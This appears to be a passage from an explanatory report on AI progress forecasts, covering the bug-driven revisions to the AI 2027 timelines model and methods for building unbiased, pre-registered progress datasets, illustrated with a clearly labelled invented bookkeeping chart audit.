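The dispute also involved data selection. A graph published with *AI 2027* omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data, which made the curve look better. The forecasters told titotal that those models' horizons were too short to mean anything, but the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. Ignoring all three models is defensible because METR measured such short horizons with a different kind of task, but that is a reason to state a cutoff in advance. Lifland later agreed that the graph did not represent the forecasting model.

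The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this supported an accelerating curve. titotal showed that this was evidence against one, because shrinking delays make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The most damaging error came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI tools had been holding researchers back. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the speed-up from AI assistance between 1.1 today and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code took the geometric mean of the two, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the amounts above 1 and then add 1:

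1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months. In total, corrections by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and smaller ones by the forecasters themselves, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Testing the model on past dates might have caught the problem, but the forecasters hadn't done this before publishing it.

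The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's successor to the *AI 2027* models, put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Most of the change came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new data. Lifland set his own forecast later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085, which describes the evidence better than any single date.

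The curve's shape remained a problem. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), noted that one number, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, could move the new model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He built an alternative with 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33 and left out time horizons altogether:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

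S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. When f is one half, people concentrate on the remaining half of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that is assumed never to reach 100%, which is deliberately cautious.

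Kwa's median date for 99% automation was 2032. This is similar to the AI Futures Project's dates, but the agreement only mildly supports either model, because Kwa based his model on theirs and took his inputs from other forecasts and from asking around. The date depended most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Under his range of assumptions, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He thought the model probably couldn't be tested on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

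### When efficiency depends on scale

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. In their model it can if

(g_A/g_R) × ε × 6.5 > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The ratio measures how much researchers' work raises efficiency. The 6.5 is the estimated effect of efficiency on capability, and ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's published points are smaller than the units of the original analysis.

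They assumed that efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, so the ratio is 1 and ε must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, below the required 15%, although the researchers think the effect is growing.

This conclusion depends on the efficiency estimate. The table keeps their other figures and changes only the growth rate of efficiency, using estimates they cite.

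| Efficiency growth per year | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold (all training methods) | 7% |

At tenfold growth, the engineers' 9% a point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind that figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the 9% would fall to about 4%, which is too low in every row of the table.

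Their calculation also treats efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so that a tenfold gain in either has the same effect. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, suggest otherwise. To show what is at stake, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds a larger computer. A forecaster who assumed C = A × T would expect a capability of 100,000. In a world like this, automated researchers could make one round of rapid progress and then have to wait for chips.

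The historical record may exaggerate this limit because of how researchers chose what to work on. Compute was growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large training runs and little reason to look for methods that suited small ones. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have the opposite incentive. Past algorithms are a selected sample of possible ones, and nobody knows how many good methods for small training runs are still undiscovered.

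### Past forecasts and their outcomes

A simple test starts from METR's horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and applies the growth rates available to forecasters that spring. Those rates give the following horizons for November 2026, 20 months later. The two *AI 2027* rows use only that model's basic growth curves, without its extra speed-up from AI research.

| Growth assumed from March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
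|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months (*AI 2027*, exponential) | 22 hours |
| Each doubling 10% faster (*AI 2027*, accelerating) | 48 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months (METR's trend for 2024–2025) | 52 hours |
| Measured | 27 hours |

The forecast based on the longest history was by far the worst, and it predicted growth that was too slow. The other three are within a factor of two of the measured value, which is uncertain and comes from newer, harder tasks. The result is strong evidence against the seven-month trend, but it can't show whether growth is exponential or faster.

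Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, are harder to score. The AI Futures Project reviewed several that relied on growth in computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. With updated figures, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power grew and algorithms improved faster than he expected.

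The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record, but Moravec's first date was clearly wrong, and most of the other dates haven't arrived yet. Kurzweil and Legg are also easy to remember because their dates now look plausible. A fair test of the method would start from a list of everyone who used it around 2000, including those with forgotten forecasts.

According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were about three times too low for several decades. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Interpolating gives about 3.5 cents for 2025. They put the cost for large plants at two-thirds of that for home systems, which gives about 2.3 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency's figure for new plants in 2025 was 4.4 cents, nearly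 twice the forecast for large plants, though adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap. The outcome is well within their expected error, but that range was about tenfold.

Selection can also make AI forecasts too slow, because public curves leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose the leading company released its models immediately in March 2025 but was holding them back for four months by November 2026. Its internal horizon would have doubled every 3.4 months, compared with every 4.2 months on the public curve, and would be about 60 hours by November 2026. A forecaster using the public curve would expect a 167-hour horizon in 11 months, but the company would reach that horizon internally in about five.

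## Building a dataset that others can check

Outsiders can't add a company's unreleased models to a chart, but they can build the rest of the dataset so that readers can change any choice they disagree with and see how far the curve moves. The order of the steps matters because it is hard to judge fairly which cases belong in a trend after seeing how each one changes it.

| Step | Reason | Sign that someone skipped it |
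|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Some decisions need the best result and others the typical one | The title claims more than the data cover |
| 2. Define the population and the sampling frame | Without a list of possible cases, nobody can tell what is missing | The cases are "key examples" from no stated list |
| 3. Write an inclusion rule that ignores the outcome | A rule that favours progress will find it | Every case improved |
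| 4. Fix the measure before seeing the trend | The steepest of several measures is tempting | The unit changes partway along the curve |
| 5. Record failures and exclusions | More attempts produce better records | There is no count of omitted cases |
| 6. Keep dated versions | Definitions and old values change | Nobody can reproduce last year's chart |
| 7. Set a rule for missing values | Guesses tend to follow the expected trend | Estimates and measurements look alike |
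| 8. Re-estimate under other reasonable rules | The result may depend on an arbitrary choice | The author gives one growth rate and no alternatives |
| 9. Test on later data | A curve can fit the past and still predict badly | The test reuses data that shaped the method |

### Finding the cases

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) followed most of these steps to study how far academic papers about AI lag behind the best available models. Its inclusion rule admitted papers that tested a named language model on applied work, such as medicine or law, and reported a numerical result, however old or weak the model was. The sampling frame was the 112,303 records returned by a keyword search of OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, and 18,574 of them met the rule.

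The first search stopped at 76,940 records because OpenAlex limited the number of rows. The researchers repeated it without the limit and found another 35,363. If a database lists its most cited papers first, a limit like this could leave out the less cited ones without anyone noticing.

They also estimated what their keywords had missed. A paper about "a conversational assistant" might test GPT-4 without naming it in the title or abstract. They took a random sample of 9,379 records that the search hadn't found, all from related topics, and 336 met the inclusion rule. At that rate, the search had found only about 60% of the eligible papers on those topics since 2023. The missed papers were similar in most respects to the ones found, though they may have tested models even further behind. Someone building a progress curve could run the same check with a second list of technologies.

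Neutral frames contain many irrelevant or trivial cases. About five in six of the OpenAlex records didn't qualify. In the patent survey, hair removal and network software each counted as one technology domain. An analyst who cares about economic importance can weight each technology by its sales, as long as she chooses the weights before seeing the rates of improvement.

The best sampling frames list cases before anyone knows how they turned out. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) used grant records instead of published papers to find large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 84 trials whose main results Kaplan and Irvin looked for, 10 had never been published, so a search of medical journals would have missed them. Strict rules can also shrink a dataset quickly. The study began with 4,089 individual years of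 grant funding and ended with 55 trials, too few to say much about any one type of drug.

Readers can apply an inclusion rule more consistently if they see how it handles difficult cases. Epoch AI gives several examples for its database of AI models, which includes an early neural learning machine that has no paper of its own but excludes an early theoretical work on the same subject because nobody trained a model for it. For AI tests, the equivalent is a rule for choosing tasks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, records whether a test's developers published their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks before they built it.

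### Measures, versions and missing values

A measure fixed in advance can become obsolete. Fithian thinks it will be difficult to extend METR's time horizons past tasks of about 30 hours, and the best public models have nearly reached that length. The makers of an obsolete measure can link it to its replacement by using the scores of models tested on both.

Dated copies matter most for datasets that keep changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the downloadable file changes daily, so someone checking an analysis from June needs the file from June. A written change log helps only if it is specific. In a log entry from May 2025, Epoch AI notes that it clarified its criterion for frontier models but doesn't give the old or new version.

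A dataset needs a written rule for filling in missing values, because without one people will usually guess a value that fits the trend. When Epoch AI knows only the year of a model's release, it enters 1 July. That date can be wrong by up to six months, and training compute that grows fivefold a year rises 2.2-fold in that time. The errors should roughly cancel out if releases are spread evenly over the year. An analyst who doubts this can drop the models dated 1 July and fit the trend again.

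Gringras and Salahshoor found a testing date in only 18% of the papers they could read in full. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Using these dates, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the gap was only 3.52 points.

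Both results show a lag, but its size is much less certain. Researchers who report dates may also be more careful to use recent models. Alternatively, 180 days may be too short. If the tests took place earlier, the best model available then was weaker and the gap was smaller. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with known dates would help separate these explanations.

### Pre-registration

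In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) define pre-registration as "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes". Researchers usually post a time-stamped plan to a public registry. This protects against honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation, since people who have seen a result easily come to believe that they would have analysed the data the same way without seeing it.

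The heart disease trials show that a plan can prevent researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, researchers registered every trial and named its main outcome beforehand, and only 2 of 25 found a benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed around that time and newer drugs may have been less effective. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half could have reported a success.

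Pre-registration doesn't always have this effect. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies with and without it and found no difference in the share of positive results, although the pre-registered studies had larger samples. A plan also does little good if it is vague or if nobody checks it. Nosek and colleagues add that a researcher who registers 20 studies and discusses only the one that worked can still mislead people. Some services let users keep their plans private forever.

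The main difficulty in planning a study of a progress curve is that the past is already known. Anyone planning to study computer chips, for example, knows that they improved enormously. Nosek and colleagues suggest stating what the analyst already knew, or sealing part of the data until the plan is final. Researchers can change a plan if they report the changes. Gringras and Salahshoor, for instance, switched to a cheaper AI model for reading the papers and listed this as a deviation.

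*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can register an estimate or a test on held-out data instead of a test of statistical significance. A significance test would be of little use when nobody doubts that a technology is improving. A forecaster could instead register how she will calculate a doubling time next March, including which models will count.

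AI researchers can often get new data within months. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an experiment and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In a test registered on 25 March 2026, they used questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). Of the seven setups that had produced a false result with the previous model, six did not produce one with the next model.

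Their method depends on a rule for eligible models clear enough for a stranger to apply. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on criteria such as price or minimum test scores, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears. Without such a rule, a forecaster could wait for a model that fits the trend and call it the first relevant one. Even with a rule, later data are not a complete safeguard, because about a quarter of the false results in the researchers' wider analysis of 20 models carried over to the next model.

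### Specification curves

Registering one analysis doesn't help much if several others were equally reasonable. In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson propose running all the reasonable ones, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. Researchers then plot the estimates in order of size, mark the choices behind each one underneath, and test whether the whole set is compatible with no effect.

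They applied this to a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The analysis involved five main decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and the reasonable options made 1,728 combinations. Most pointed in the same direction as the original study, but only 37, or about 2%, gave a statistically significant result in its favour. Four published critiques had already disputed individual choices. The curve made most of that debate unnecessary, because changing almost any arbitrary decision removed the significant result.

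Listing the options used to take a lot of work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026), Gao and Xiao had AI agents do it for ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars per study. One agent listed the possible choices, a second rejected invalid ones before anyone saw an estimate, a third ran the analyses, and a fourth checked the work. Across 1,755 estimates, the direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but its statistical significance often changed. In one study, every valid version of the analysis agreed with the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. Agents may miss some reasonable options. In a pilot experiment, they explored a narrower range than human researchers had.

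The same method works for a progress curve. Three samples, four starting years, two measures and two ways of handling unusual cases would give 48 doubling times. If they all fell between five and seven months, the choices would make little difference. If they ranged from three months to two years, the plot would show which choice mattered most. An analyst can raise the share of estimates that support a claim by adding more variants of a favourable choice, so that share is not the probability that the claim is true.

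Researchers can settle some choices by testing how well each option predicts new cases. Fithian compared several formulas for METR's time horizons by fitting each to most of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Keeping whole families together prevented the formulas from being fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. Formulas that let difficulty rise unevenly with task length beat the standard straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. None of the formulas used release dates, so they could not have created the upward trend by themselves.

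### Weighting the cases that are present

Sometimes an analyst knows that a sample is lopsided and can correct it. Suppose a field has 100 technologies, of which 20 improve by 30% a year and 80 improve by 2% a year. A database records each fast technology with a probability of 0.8 and each slow one with a probability of 0.2. The expected sample contains 16 fast technologies and 16 slow ones, so its average improvement rate is 16% a year. The true average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%.

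Inverse-probability weighting counts each recorded case as 1/π cases, where π is its probability of being recorded:

estimated mean = Σ(y/π) / Σ(1/π)

Here y is the rate of improvement. Each fast technology counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 technologies and each slow one as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted average is

(16 × 1.25 × 30 + 16 × 5 × 2) / (16 × 1.25 + 16 × 5) = 760/100 = 7.6%

This works only if the probabilities are right. An analyst who thought slow technologies had a 0.4 chance of being recorded would get 11.3%. In practice, analysts estimate the probabilities from characteristics such as a technology's field, country and decade. They have to assume that fast and slow technologies with the same characteristics were equally likely to be recorded, which is doubtful if people keep better records of things that improve.

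Small probabilities also make the result unstable, because a few cases count heavily. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a hospital study, used weighting because doctors had ordered a blood test for only some patients. The largest weight was about 36 times the average. Weighting raised one estimated rate of positive results from 8.01% to 11.06%, but capping the extreme weights lowered it to 8.61%.

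Weighting can't correct for a group that is never recorded. The sample would then contain only the 16 fast technologies, all with a value of 30%, so any weighted average would also be 30%. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* notes that the observed data alone can't show whether some cases had no chance of being observed, and recommends testing how much the result would change if so. An analyst can also limit the conclusion to the groups that appear in the sample, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that this changes which population the result describes.

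A sampling frame lets the analyst account for technologies that have no data. If the frame lists 100 technologies, 84 of them have no data, and each of those 84 is assumed to improve by between 0% and 30% a year, then the average for all 100 is between 4.8% and 30%. That range is wide, but it includes the true average if the assumption holds.

### Other corrections

The economist James Heckman developed a method for cases in which unobserved factors affect both the outcome and the chance of being recorded. It uses two equations:

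rate of improvement: y = βx + u

recorded if: γz + v > 0

Here x and z are known characteristics, and u and v are unobserved influences. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ and 1, the average rate among recorded technologies is

βx + ρσ·λ(γz), where λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ is the area to its left. The second term is the bias. If half of a group of technologies are recorded, λ is about 0.8, so with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 percentage points, the recorded average is 4 points too high. The analyst estimates γ from a list of both recorded and unrecorded technologies, then includes λ in the regression for y.

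The method is reliable only if z includes a variable that affects whether data are recorded but does not affect progress. A law that required price reports from some industries might qualify, unless lawmakers chose industries whose prices were changing quickly. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve.

Truncated regression is for samples with a known cutoff, such as a database that excludes technologies improving by less than 10% a year. If the true rates followed a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the recorded average would be about 18%. The method finds the complete bell curve whose upper part best matches the recorded cases. It needs no information about the excluded cases, but this makes it risky, because the recorded cases would look exactly the same if the field also contained hundreds of technologies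 that hadn't improved at all.

Instruments and randomised experiments deal with a different problem, in which people choose the variable whose effect the analyst wants to measure. An instrument is an outside event that affects the outcome only by changing that variable, such as the late chip delivery Whitfill had in mind. If delays cut training compute tenfold and lowered test scores by 4 points, the analyst can estimate that tenfold more compute raises scores by 4 points. The estimate fails if companies cancel their delayed models, because the weakest results would then be missing.

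Random assignment removes the need for a lucky event, but it works only on the cases that enter the experiment. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had software developers submit tasks and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

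In an earlier trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing. A line joining the two trials would mix any improvement in AI with changes in who took part and which tasks they submitted.

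### Auditing an invented chart

Suppose a software company publishes a chart in January 2026 called "AI bookkeeping doubles every four months". It shows the longest run of invoices that each of eight well-known products has processed without a mistake. The record rises from 10 in January 2024 to 640 two years later. At that rate, it would pass 1,000 in March 2026. An accountants' association hires auditors to check whether its members can soon stop reviewing every invoice.

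The auditors start with the question the association needs answered. Its members use many different products, so it needs to know when a typical product will average 1,000 invoices between mistakes, but the chart shows the best run by any product. The auditors then apply the remaining steps in order, and each row below includes the corrections from the rows above it.

| After this step | January 2024 | January 2026 | Doubling time |
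|---|---|---|---|
| Published chart | 10 | 640 | 4.0 months |
| Sampling frame and inclusion rule | 6 | 216 | 4.6 months |
| Fixed measure | 6 | 60 | 7.2 months |
| Failures included | 5 | 60 | 6.7 months |
| Original version of the test | 5 | 40 | 8.0 months |
| Missing values | 5 | 30–50 | 7.2–9.3 months |

The auditors use archived pages from an online software shop as their sampling frame. The shop listed 15 bookkeeping products at each date. The auditors include every product that claimed to read invoices, whereas the company had chosen those that "showed major progress". They also use the median product instead of the best.

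The biggest problem is how the company measured its products. It ran each early product once and each recent product 20 times, then reported the longest run. If mistakes occur at random, the longest of 20 runs is about 3.6 times the average run, so correcting for this reduces 216 to 60. This correction alone adds more than two and a half months to the doubling time.

Corrections can make progress look faster or slower. The company had left out three 2024 products that crashed on the first invoice. Counting them as zero lowers the early median from 6 to 5 and makes growth look slightly faster. An old copy of the test shows that the company removed handwritten invoices in 2025, which made the test easier for the later products. On the original test, the later products' median is 40.

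Four of the recent products have no results because their makers refused to allow testing. The auditors calculate the median twice rather than guess the missing scores from the trend. The median is 30 if all four are worse than the others and 50 if all four are better.

Next, they try other reasonable rules. Combining two kinds of average, three starting dates, two treatments of the missing products and two definitions of a mistake gives 24 estimates, ranging from 6.5 to 11 months. All of them show rapid improvement, but none is close to four months.

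Finally, the auditors register a plan to test the first ten eligible products that the shop adds over the next six months. Starting from 40, an eight-month doubling time predicts a median of about 67 by July, and a four-month one predicts about 113. The measured median is 70. This is good evidence against the company's four-month doubling time, although six months is too short to distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a nine-month one.

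Going from 40 invoices between mistakes to 1,000 takes 4.6 doublings. At eight months per doubling, the typical product reaches 1,000 in early 2029, about three years later than the chart suggested. The 24 estimates range from mid-2028 to spring 2030. A firm that can identify and afford the best product could stop checking its invoices sooner, but the association would be wrong to advise all its members to do so.
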